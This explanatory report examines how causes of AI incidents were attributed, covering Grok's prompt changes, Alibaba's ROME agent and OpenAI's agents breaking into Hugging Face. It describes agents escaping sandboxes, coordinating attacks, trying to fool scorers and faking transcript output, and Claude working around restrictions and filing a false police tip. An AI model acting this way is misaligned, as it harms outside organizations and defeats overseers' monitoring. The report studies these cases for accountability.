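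The investigators found a little anomalous activity and couldn't entirely rule out individual attacks, though they thought these were too small to have slowed the site. A friend of Bray told Gizmodo that the investigators had never contacted Bray, which is a serious gap in an inquiry into Bray's reasoning. Gizmodo's headline is also stronger than the inspector general's conclusion that the claim was at best "a rush to judgment". The inspector general did ask the Justice Department to consider whether officials had lied to Congress, but prosecutors declined the case.

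### An employee's change to Grok, May 2025

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, where users can call on it in public conversations. In mid-May 2025 it began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. There is no evidence of such a genocide, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

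The pattern of replies already suggested that users weren't the cause. Someone who asks about a pitcher's salary isn't trying to provoke a speech about South Africa, and when the same topic appears in unrelated conversations, the most likely cause is something those conversations share, such as the system instructions. Grok also generated replies saying that its instructions required it to accept the claim and mention it even in unrelated answers. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* rightly treats these replies as weak evidence, since a chatbot can generate a false description of its instructions.

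On May 15, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said an employee had got around its code review, and it later called that person a "rogue employee" (Gold, *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*). xAI also blamed the change for Grok's claim to be "skeptical" that six million Jews died in the Holocaust.

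xAI's account is incomplete, though nobody has shown it to be wrong. The company didn't disclose how the employee had changed Grok, who the employee was, or why they did it. An instruction about South Africa wouldn't obviously make a chatbot doubt the Holocaust death toll, and outsiders can't test the connection without the instruction's wording. People were more curious about the employee because Musk had promoted the same claims about South Africa, but that isn't evidence that he ordered the change.

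An insider's change differs from both an outside attack and an ordinary coding mistake. Whether the insider was an adversary depends on what they wanted. They may have meant to push a political message through the chatbot, or thought they were improving it. Someone else could also have used the employee's account. Bypassing the review is consistent with all three explanations. Login records, messages to colleagues and any attempt to hide the edit would help investigators choose between them.

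xAI had already reported an insider with good intentions. In February 2025 users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a new employee from OpenAI who "thought it would help". Babuschkin also told critics that "the system is working as it should", because users could see the instructions and xAI had removed the line once they complained, according to Fortune (2025).

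That explanation was too generous to xAI. Less than three months later, an employee again changed the instructions without proper approval, so the company's review process was part of the cause, whatever the employee's motive. In May, xAI promised that staff would no longer be able to change the instructions without review. In July, lawmakers were still asking which checks the company had put in place (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

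### "Too eager to please": Grok in July 2025

The lawmakers wrote because of another incident involving Grok. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and attacked people with Jewish surnames. The next day, Musk attributed this to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants* (2025) treated this as an attempt to blame users, although Musk also criticized Grok for going along with them.

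The posts partly supported Musk's explanation. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that neo-Nazi accounts had goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. Another user asked which historical figure would be best suited to "deal with this problem", and Grok chose Hitler.

But the outburst seems to have begun with a harmless question. According to WIRED's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025), a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok named her as Cindy Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in a flood, and added an unprompted antisemitic remark about the surname. The woman apparently had no connection with the name. An account called Cindy Steinberg had posted cruel comments about the flood, and Czopek describes the account as a troll. There is no public evidence that this provocateur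 was trying to influence Grok.

Grok's own explanations did not help establish the cause. When a user asked about one of the posts, Grok first denied writing it, then blamed a troll for exploiting a prompt injection weakness, and also mentioned an "unauthorized modification", the phrase xAI had used in May. Elsewhere it cited "Elon's recent tweaks". A language model has no reliable access to the causes of its answers, and Grok could easily have based these explanations on what people were saying about it.

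#### What xAI found

xAI published a different explanation late on July 11. An update on July 7, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, had brought back old instructions that controlled how Grok read posts on X. They were active for 16 hours, which would put the end at about 3 p.m. on July 8. That fits NPR's report that Grok stopped giving text answers in public that afternoon.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablation tests, removing parts of Grok's instructions to see whether its behavior changed. xAI concluded that three passages together made Grok follow the earlier posts in a thread, even hateful ones, when it should have refused (Willison, 2025). The passages told Grok to speak bluntly without worrying about offending people, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

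Musk said that Grok gave in to users too easily, and xAI mostly explained why rather than contradicting him. Some users were deliberately provoking Grok, and a mistaken update by xAI had made provocation much more effective. The incident combined organic misuse with an intrinsic fault. Neither Musk nor xAI presented evidence that the users were coordinated. Musk's account was misleading mainly because it left out the update, so readers could think that hostile users had broken a chatbot that was otherwise working normally.

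xAI's version also covers some of the unprovoked posts. If Grok had orders to match the tone of a thread, a neutral question in a hateful thread could produce a hateful answer. However, xAI didn't publish how many tests it ran or how often the behavior returned when engineers put the passages back.

#### What the update doesn't explain

The timing is the best evidence that xAI's account is incomplete. This sequence combines xAI's statements with reports from WIRED and NPR, and with Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025).

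| Date in July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| 5 | Grok writes that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios |
| 6 | xAI's published instructions tell Grok to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims; Grok says "Jewish executives" put subversive themes in films |
| 7 | Late in the evening, the update that xAI later blames goes live |
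| 8 | Grok praises Hitler; xAI removes the "politically incorrect" instruction and stops Grok's text replies |
| 9 | Musk says Grok was too compliant |
| 11 | xAI blames the update |

An update on the night of July 7 can't have caused posts on July 5 and 6. Those posts were milder, and the Hollywood question on July 6 was leading, so the update may still explain why Grok became so much worse on July 8. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council pointed out that Grok had used "every damn time" hundreds of times. The phrase is an antisemitic meme when it refers to Jewish surnames. His observation would be stronger evidence of an older problem if there were a count of the uses that were antisemitic and came before the update.

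The July 6 instruction may also have contributed. It resembles one of the old passages, but xAI didn't list it among the causes, even though it removed the line on the day of the incident. To check, engineers would have to test Grok with the July 6 instruction and the old passages together, with each alone, and with neither. xAI may have done this, but it didn't say so in its statement.

The New York Times later ran a partial test, according to The Decoder, putting 41 political questions to Grok under the various instructions that xAI had published over time. Under the mid-May instructions, Grok took no position on whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but under those from July 6 it did. This is good evidence that the published instructions could change Grok's political answers. But the reporters used Grok's API and didn't recreate the X threads or the hidden old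 instructions, so the result can't show what caused the praise of Hitler.

In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress that the incident was "a bug, plain and simple" and the underlying model had "remained unaffected", Jewish Insider reported. The lawmakers had asked why the posts shouldn't be seen as reflecting biases in Grok's training data. Lim replied that nobody had altered the training data or the model in this incident.

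Lim's answer covers what changed in July but not what Grok had learned before. None of the three passages mentions Jews or Hitler, so the antisemitic content must have come from the model's training, posts it read on X, or both. Engineers could estimate how much training contributed by giving the same instructions and threads to other companies' models. If those models matched the users' blunt tone without the antisemitism, the problem would lie partly in Grok itself.

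The incident then affected Grok's later answers. Grok 4 was released on July 9 and had no surname. When users asked for one, it searched the web and found the jokes about "MechaHitler", according to xAI's explanation, which Willison recorded. An investigator who saw only the answer might have thought that the old instructions were back or that trolls had planted the name. This time xAI had to instruct Grok not to rely on outside sources about its identity.

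### The intruder that was the model in training

Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, first considered the possibility of an attack when they investigated alarms on their own servers. They were using reinforcement learning to train ROME, an agent that writes and runs code, which meant letting it attempt tasks repeatedly and rewarding success. *Let It Flow*, their paper on the project, describes a burst of security violations that the company's firewall flagged early one morning. The violations included attempts from the training servers to probe the internal network, and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

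The team at first treated this as what *Let It Flow* (2025) calls "a conventional security incident", such as a break-in or a badly configured limit on outgoing traffic. That was reasonable, because intruders often hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency, and the team also found a connection from one server to an outside address that could have given someone remote access.

The break-in theory became less convincing when the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs. The researchers compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular attempts at a task in which the agent was using tools and running code. They then read the logs of those attempts and found that the agent had started the tool calls that led to the traffic, although its instructions didn't call for any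 of it.

A log of the agent issuing the command that opens the connection is much better evidence than a match between the times of the alert and the agent's activity. ROME's training system can run tens of thousands of separate environments at once, so some agent will be running code at almost any moment, and an alert will nearly always coincide with agent activity. Without the logged commands, the team would have had good reason to suspect its own agents but no proof.

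The researchers concluded that the behavior had emerged as a side effect of reinforcement learning. The logs support the claim that the agent took the actions, but they are weaker evidence of why it did. *Let It Flow* says that the task prompts didn't request mining or remote access. It doesn't report whether the researchers checked the files and software packages that the agent had read, where an outsider could have hidden instructions. This is plausible because the team drew material for its training tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories. Running the same tasks with an earlier version of the model would also have shown whether reinforcement learning made the behavior more common.

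Part of the original theory may also have been right. The agent was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on network access, but its traffic got out, so the limits were either missing or didn't work as intended. Badly configured outgoing traffic, which the team suspected early on, could therefore explain how the agent reached the internet, but not why it tried. The paper includes neither the logs nor a count of the episodes, so outsiders can't investigate further.

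### Why early explanations go wrong

In the FCC case and the July Grok case, senior people named a cause before showing that anyone had checked the relevant records. Bray referred to an analysis that didn't exist. Musk spoke two days before xAI publicly mentioned the update, although the company says it had been investigating since the morning of July 8. A developer can avoid this by announcing that it has switched off the feature, saying which records it has checked, and admitting that it doesn't know the cause yet. The change log should be among the first records it checks.

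Musk gave a similar explanation in November 2025, after Grok claimed that he was fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. He said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated the chatbot. In *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*, Engadget objected that many of the questions were straightforward, such as who was the greatest person in modern history, and that xAI had updated Grok a few days earlier. Adversarial prompting doesn't explain why Grok gave such answers to simple questions, though some users probably did compete to get the silliest answer. When Engadget asked xAI about the posts, the company replied "Legacy Media Lies" and didn't address the questions.

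People also tend to stop looking once they have found an attacker or a fault. The FCC's website failed because of both a surge of visitors and its design. In July, trolls provoked Grok, and xAI's instructions made it easy to provoke. Microsoft's Tay had the same combination of hostile users and weak design nine years earlier. Investigators who find a hostile prompt should still test it on the previous version of the system, and if they find a faulty update, they should still check whether anyone was exploiting it.

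The early explanations also tended to favor the organizations giving them. The inspector general found that FCC staff had presented the disruption as a crime "rather than apparent shortcomings in the system". In 2025, xAI variously blamed a new employee from OpenAI, a rogue employee, manipulative users and forgotten code. Some of these explanations are probably true, but each directs blame away from the company's leaders and the model it sells, so each needs as much evidence as an embarrassing explanation would.

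By the same reasoning, Alibaba's researchers deserve some extra trust because they blamed their own model when they could have reported a break-in or said nothing. The admission had some benefit for them, since it advertised how capable the agent was, and *Let It Flow* describes its authors as "impressed". Still, few companies would invent a story in which their product secretly mined cryptocurrency on their own servers.

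### The reversals nobody hears about

These cases do not show that claims of an attack are usually wrong. They leave out first explanations that were right, as well as wrong ones that nobody outside the developer could check. The public sees only the errors that somebody had the access and the motivation to find. The FCC had an inspector general, and Grok's failures happened on a public network where users saved screenshots.

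Publicly known reversals don't show how often developers' first explanations are wrong. Suppose that developers blame outsiders for 100 incidents and are wrong about 10 of them, and that the public learns of four of those mistakes. Readers couldn't work out the error rate without knowing about the other 96 incidents. The public could also learn of only four mistakes if developers were wrong half the time.

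The direction of the known reversals may also be misleading. In the FCC and ROME cases, and in the intrusion at Hugging Face that investigators traced to OpenAI's models, suspicion moved from outside attackers to a more innocent or internal cause. Journalists and lawmakers have much more reason to challenge a company that says it was attacked, since it may be avoiding responsibility, than one that admits to a bug. If an attacker had secretly caused an incident that a developer blamed on a faulty update, the developer would probably fix the update, apologize and close the investigation.

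## How was an apparent outside attack traced to OpenAI's own models?

In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company reported the break-in to law enforcement. Nine days after the intruder first got in, OpenAI realized that its own AI agents were probably responsible. It had been testing them in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. Both companies have described their investigations, so outsiders can follow most of the steps that led to this conclusion.

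### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, and the company had a log of more than 17,000 of their actions. Investigators used language models to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials (passwords, keys and other login details) the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They tried commercial models first, but safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands, so they ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on their own machines.

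A developer was testing its own model with some safeguards switched off, but Hugging Face could not tell this from the log, which recorded what the agents had done but not which model was behind them or what instructions they had. Hugging Face suggested that the agents were using either a commercial model whose user had got around its safeguards or an open model that had none. In both cases, somebody would have been using the model to attack.

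Hugging Face noticed one clue that fits the true explanation. The agents seemed to run on software made for security research, but criminals can download such software too. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the breach as the work of an unidentified attacker.

### How OpenAI recognized its own agents

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI gave each agent a separate sandbox to keep the agents apart, but they discovered that they could leave each other messages on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the agents reached the internet through flaws in that server, then got into Hugging Face using login details left exposed online and weaknesses in the site's systems.

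| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet from OpenAI's test environment |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems, and staff begin to stop the tests |
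| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies compare records |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were involved |

When OpenAI got in touch on July 17, it thought it might be a victim. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone checked that day whether its own agents were responsible, although it had launched tens of thousands of them in a hacking test the week before.

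The July 19 alert came from agents that were attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and OpenAI says this activity played no part in the earlier break-in at Hugging Face. The discovery therefore involved some luck, since agents that had stopped on July 13 would not have set off the alert.

Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found an account on an outside storage service where agents had been keeping files. They preserved the files before removing them from public view. The files included credentials for Hugging Face, so OpenAI contacted the company again.

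### Why three matches are better than one

The two companies found three things in common. Each could have had an explanation that didn't involve a single intruder.

| Match | How two unrelated incidents could produce it |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found | Some credentials were exposed online, so two thieves could have taken the same ones |
| The host name (network name) of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation | OpenAI was a customer, so one of its machines might appear in ordinary traffic, or an intruder could have planted the name |
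| Hugging Face had come across the same outside storage account | The account belonged to someone whose login details were exposed online, so two intruders could have used it |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before anyone compared records, the odds that the two incidents were the same were 1 to 1,000, and that each match was 100 times as likely if they were the same as if they were different. One match would raise the probability that they were the same to about 9%, two to about 91%, and three to about 99.9%.

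That calculation treats the matches as independent, but they aren't entirely. OpenAI found the credentials in the storage account, so an unrelated thief who used the account could have produced both matches. The host name is separate evidence because it connects Hugging Face's records to a machine inside OpenAI. If the credentials and the account count as one match, the probability is still 91%. The real starting odds were also probably better than 1 to 1,000, since both companies were dealing with AI agents active in the same month.

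The owner of the storage account was not involved in the intrusion. An investigator who found only the account might have accused that person, just as the owner of a stolen API key can look like an attacker.

The matches showed that the companies were almost certainly investigating the same incident. They didn't show that OpenAI's models had caused it, because an outsider who had broken into OpenAI and used its server to attack Hugging Face would have left the same traces. OpenAI needed its transcripts of the agents' reasoning and commands to rule that out, just as Alibaba's researchers had needed the logged commands of their agent ROME.

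*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI examining many of these transcripts. The researchers were two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board. To check whether the transcripts covered the right agents, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

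This makes it unlikely that a person posed as an agent and gave the orders. Someone could still have written a handful of messages, but there is no evidence that anyone did, and the transcripts show agents finding the board and deciding to join the attack.

### The warnings OpenAI had already investigated

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of the problem well before July 19. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and getting onto the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

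The responders had identified their own models as the cause more than three weeks before OpenAI connected the models to Hugging Face, but they misjudged how serious it was. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alarm during one is easy to dismiss.

The agents then used the server so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator access to it. They took the server offline, canceled the agents' credentials and started a replacement that blocked the known weaknesses. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the company that makes the server software. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents regained internet access early on July 8.

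OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board at the time or understand what the communication between agents meant. The responders on June 27 did know about the board, and OpenAI doesn't explain why their finding hadn't reached the people who decided what to do in July.

Evidence of coordination was useful even though OpenAI already knew whose agents were involved, because it would have changed how the July outage looked. Closing a flaw may be enough if only one agent has found it, but many agents sharing discoveries will probably find another way out, and whichever one finds it can tell the rest.

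OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." It also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded the system after learning what these agents had done, so catching this incident is an easier test than catching a new one.

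### A link that OpenAI did not draw

On May 26, agents in a different research project found six Hugging Face access tokens exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI says it has "no evidence that this activity is connected" to the July intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed, although the two look very similar. In both cases, agents from the same developer used the same kind of login details against the same target.

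OpenAI was right not to link the two episodes just because they were similar. Anyone can find tokens exposed online, and agents trained by the same company are likely to try similar things when they face similar obstacles. An investigator would want evidence that something passed from one group to the other, such as a stolen key or a saved set of instructions.

OpenAI did find that kind of evidence for a different pair of events. On July 19, agents based on another internal model regained administrator access to the package server with a key that earlier agents had stolen and left there. The key is good evidence of a link between the two groups of agents, because it is the kind of shared secret that Alex Stamos looked for at Facebook. It doesn't show that they were part of one plan, since the later group may just have found the key.

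The lack of evidence for a May link also depends on how thoroughly OpenAI looked. Wijk and colleagues couldn't check for one, because OpenAI limited their investigation to June 26 through July 13.

The same training may still have affected both episodes, even if nothing carried over from May to July. According to OpenAI's report, the model behind most of the July activity was in training while agents could use the earlier message board and reach the internet through the server. OpenAI also found that some models had learned to communicate through improvised channels during training, which then reinforced the habit.

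### Was it an organized attack?

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization" and compares the agents' behavior to a coordinated attack by human hackers. An organized attack normally requires people who intend it, but nobody told the agents to break into anything. They were told to use only one particular flaw for each task and warned that any other approach would fail.

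The evidence that the agents worked together is much stronger than it is for most groups of human suspects. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 took part in the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while the agent was active. Agents used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other's work. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the results.

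These messages matter because the usual statistical signs of coordination would be nearly useless here. About 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Hundreds of copies of one model, given similar tasks at the same time, will behave alike even if they never communicate. Grouping the agents by timing and technique would have correctly linked them, but partly because most of them ran on the same model, not only because they coordinated.

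The agents were also less tightly organized than the word "collective" may suggest. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had received work from the coordinator, directly or through others. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. Many agents read the board and joined in, so the attack resembled a campaign with a core group and many other participants, although nobody had planned the core group. Wijk and colleagues report that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly took part, and that cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict.

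Other accounts focus more on the lack of human control. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a report for corporate security officers, states that "No human directed the attack" and describes a single model breaking out of its sandbox. It leaves out the cooperation between agents, which helped them do things they probably couldn't have done alone. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the incident the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organization's systems by themselves from start to finish, and treat it as a failure to contain the models.

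OpenAI launched every agent, so it could also count as one actor running many accounts. But it was trying to measure what its models could do, unlike someone who deliberately runs 500 accounts to exploit a model. On the available evidence, the cause was an intrinsic fault in OpenAI's testing and training, which Hugging Face experienced as a coordinated intrusion. Hugging Face was right to treat it as an attack, since it had to remove the intruder whatever the cause.

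OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, unusually persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The first factor has good support. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved.

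OpenAI also calls the combination "rare and unexpected", which is harder to accept. Its review found that during one training run for the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't meant to touch, and unauthorized information sharing between them rose sharply. The circumstances in July may have been unusual, but the behavior had been increasing for some time.

In later experiments, OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack test infrastructure when given the instructions and software used in its products. This suggests that the test setup contributed to the incident. However, the results are preliminary, and the report does not give the number of runs. "Could" may also describe the best result rather than a typical one.

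### What did the agents want from Hugging Face?

The two investigations reached different conclusions about the motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* likewise describes an attempt to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it.

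The second explanation fits the agents' behavior better. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the codes that marked a task as solved, so they had little need for an answer key. They didn't use the codes because they believed, wrongly according to Wijk and colleagues, that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Both motives could still have been present among the 700 agents, and an agent looking for one thing would have taken the other if it found it.

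Investigators know this much about motive only because they could read the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face's log recorded the same break-in, but investigators couldn't have told from it whether the motive was cheating on a test or espionage. A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it, but here the reasoning is stronger evidence because much of it is incriminating. Agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway to help the others.

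Agents also tampered with the transcripts because they believed somebody would check them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection, contain faked command results. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of the technique. They looked for subtler fakes and found none, but can't rule them out. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs or periods, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's would think the records were cleaner than they are.

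The outside researchers had far too much text to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze it. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They also warned that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, and that it could have lied without their noticing.

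These doubts concern details such as who led whom and why, and hardly weaken the main attribution, which also rests on Hugging Face's records. That company had no reason to protect or blame OpenAI's models.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and reported it publicly. If the people affected by an incident don't notice it, the developer may take much longer to discover what its model has done.

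On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents.

The first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August, when they were gathering transcripts to share with METR and came across a set that the search had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much broader search that followed. Software checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that it flagged. The broader search found the same four incidents and nothing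 else as serious.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some less serious cases in which Claude acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In some cases Claude got around restrictions on data or tools, and in others it submitted forms it shouldn't have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and said it had notified every agency involved.

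One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message the model sent on the night of July 18, which began, "I may have information regarding this case," and went on to describe a sighting of someone near the scene.

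Nothing in those words suggests that a machine wrote them. A detective would probably have taken the sender for a witness or, if the story proved false, for a prankster or someone trying to mislead the investigation. All these explanations assume a person with a reason to write, but the real sender had no connection with the case and had picked the page at random, so looking for a motive would not have helped.

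The police never had to make that judgment, because the website had marked the tip as spam and hadn't forwarded it. They found it in their records only after Anthropic told them about it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. Persistence doesn't obviously explain the false tip. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. This gap in the instructions is at least as important as the model's persistence, and either one would be an intrinsic fault.

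Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to notify the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The nine days are easier to criticize because by then the company knew what had happened. OpenAI had informed Hugging Face the same day it recognized the connection, but Hugging Face was already looking for the intruder and could compare records. In Philadelphia nobody was looking for the sender, so Anthropic had to find the tip in its own records.

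## Who can check a developer's finding?

Anthropic found the false tip to the Philadelphia police by searching its own transcripts, and nobody outside the company can repeat that search. Most findings about model incidents have the same weakness. The developer holds most of the evidence, may be at fault, and decides what to publish.

A developer may also gain from blaming an attacker, as Microsoft and xAI could. But a company that reports a break-in admits that its security failed, so after a leak of customers' data it may prefer to report a harmless bug. Readers should want better evidence for whichever explanation would harm the company least.

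### What organizations say after a failure

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, examined how organizations and authorities publicly respond to AI incidents. They took 9,705 entries from three incident collections, with one news article for each. A language model identified the responses reported in the articles and sorted them into 32 types. About a third of the 6,893 entries it sorted mentioned an investigation, the most common type, and 288 (4%) mentioned denial or avoidance.

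That doesn't mean organizations are usually frank. Popchanovska and colleagues meant the denial category for organizations that publicly reject responsibility, deny the harm, refuse to act or keep quiet about harm they know of. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack for Tay's behavior but also apologized and promised a fix, so its response would probably fall outside the definition. The researchers also expect their figure to be too low, because an organization's silence rarely leads to an article.

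The study can't show how often explanations change either, since it used the first article linked to each incident, which may report that a company is investigating but seldom reports what it found. In a check of 100 articles, 87% of the extracted statements were faithful to the article. Most of the others left out the article's hedging or the name of whoever made the claim, so a company's promise can be recorded as a fact. To learn how often developers wrongly blame attackers, researchers would have to follow the same incidents for months and see the developers' records.

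### When secrecy is reasonable

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence back. Conversation logs contain private affairs, including those of customers whose keys an attacker stole. Published clues can also help operators avoid detection. The police may also want silence while they work. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, the FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

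These reasons justify hiding some of the evidence from the public, but not from everyone. A developer can say how many accounts it linked, how often its method links accounts by mistake, how many replays it ran and which other explanations it rejected without revealing much to an attacker. Many clues also lose their value after a few months, so the developer could publish them later. In the meantime, it could publish a hash of the evidence file, which would let a later inspector detect changes to the file, but not evidence left out from the start.

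### How sure is sure enough?

People who read a developer's finding have different decisions to make, so they need different evidence.

| Reader | Decision | What the reader needs | What the reader can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Which fix to make | A test in which the behavior stops when one element changes | The attacker's identity |
| Staff who enforce a company's rules | Whether to ban an account | Evidence that this account broke the rules | A motive or a sponsor |
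| Member of the public | Whether to believe the company | The kinds of evidence, the remaining doubts and an independent check | The raw logs |
| Regulator | Whether the developer broke a rule, and whether the incident could recur | Internal records, including earlier warnings | The attacker's name, if the safeguards were inadequate anyway |
| Court | Whether a particular party is liable or guilty | Evidence and witnesses that the other side can challenge | An account of everything else that went wrong |

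A finding can therefore meet one reader's needs without meeting another's. If a harmful answer disappears whenever an engineer removes a planted document, the engineer knows what to delete, but a prosecutor still has no suspect. In American courts, a civil claim normally has to be more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Evidence also has to withstand challenges to how it was collected. Dehghantanha and Homayoun think this will be hardest for investigators who have only a model's inputs and outputs.

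The harm a mistake would do should also affect how much proof a decision needs. Let *p* be the probability that an accusation is right, *W* the harm from acting on it when it is wrong, and *M* the harm from failing to act when it is right. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*W* from acting and *pM* from doing nothing, so acting is better when *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *M*).

If leaving an attacker's account open does four times as much harm as wrongly closing a customer's, the developer should ban any account that is more than 20% likely to be an attacker's. Up to four in five of the borderline bans would be mistakes, which is tolerable only if customers can appeal and get their accounts back quickly. If the customer is a hospital that depends on the model, a wrongful ban might do four times as much harm as the attacker would, and the threshold would rise to 80%. The developer could also slow the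 account down while it investigates, which requires less evidence because a mistake would do less harm.

A public accusation against a state is different because nobody can fully take it back. It may lead to sanctions or retaliation, and if it is wrong, the real attacker escapes attention. Naming the state also adds little immediate protection beyond bans and warnings. If a false accusation would do 49 times as much harm as staying silent about a true one, the developer needs to be at least 98% confident before accusing a state.

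These ratios are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. But developers have a reason to set both thresholds too low, because a mistake mostly harms the banned customer and the accused country, while the developer gets credit for catching someone.

### What developers have to report

Four sets of rules are most relevant to developers in December 2026, and two of them are already in effect.

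| Rules | Who has to report | First deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No practical effect before December 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | In force |
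| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

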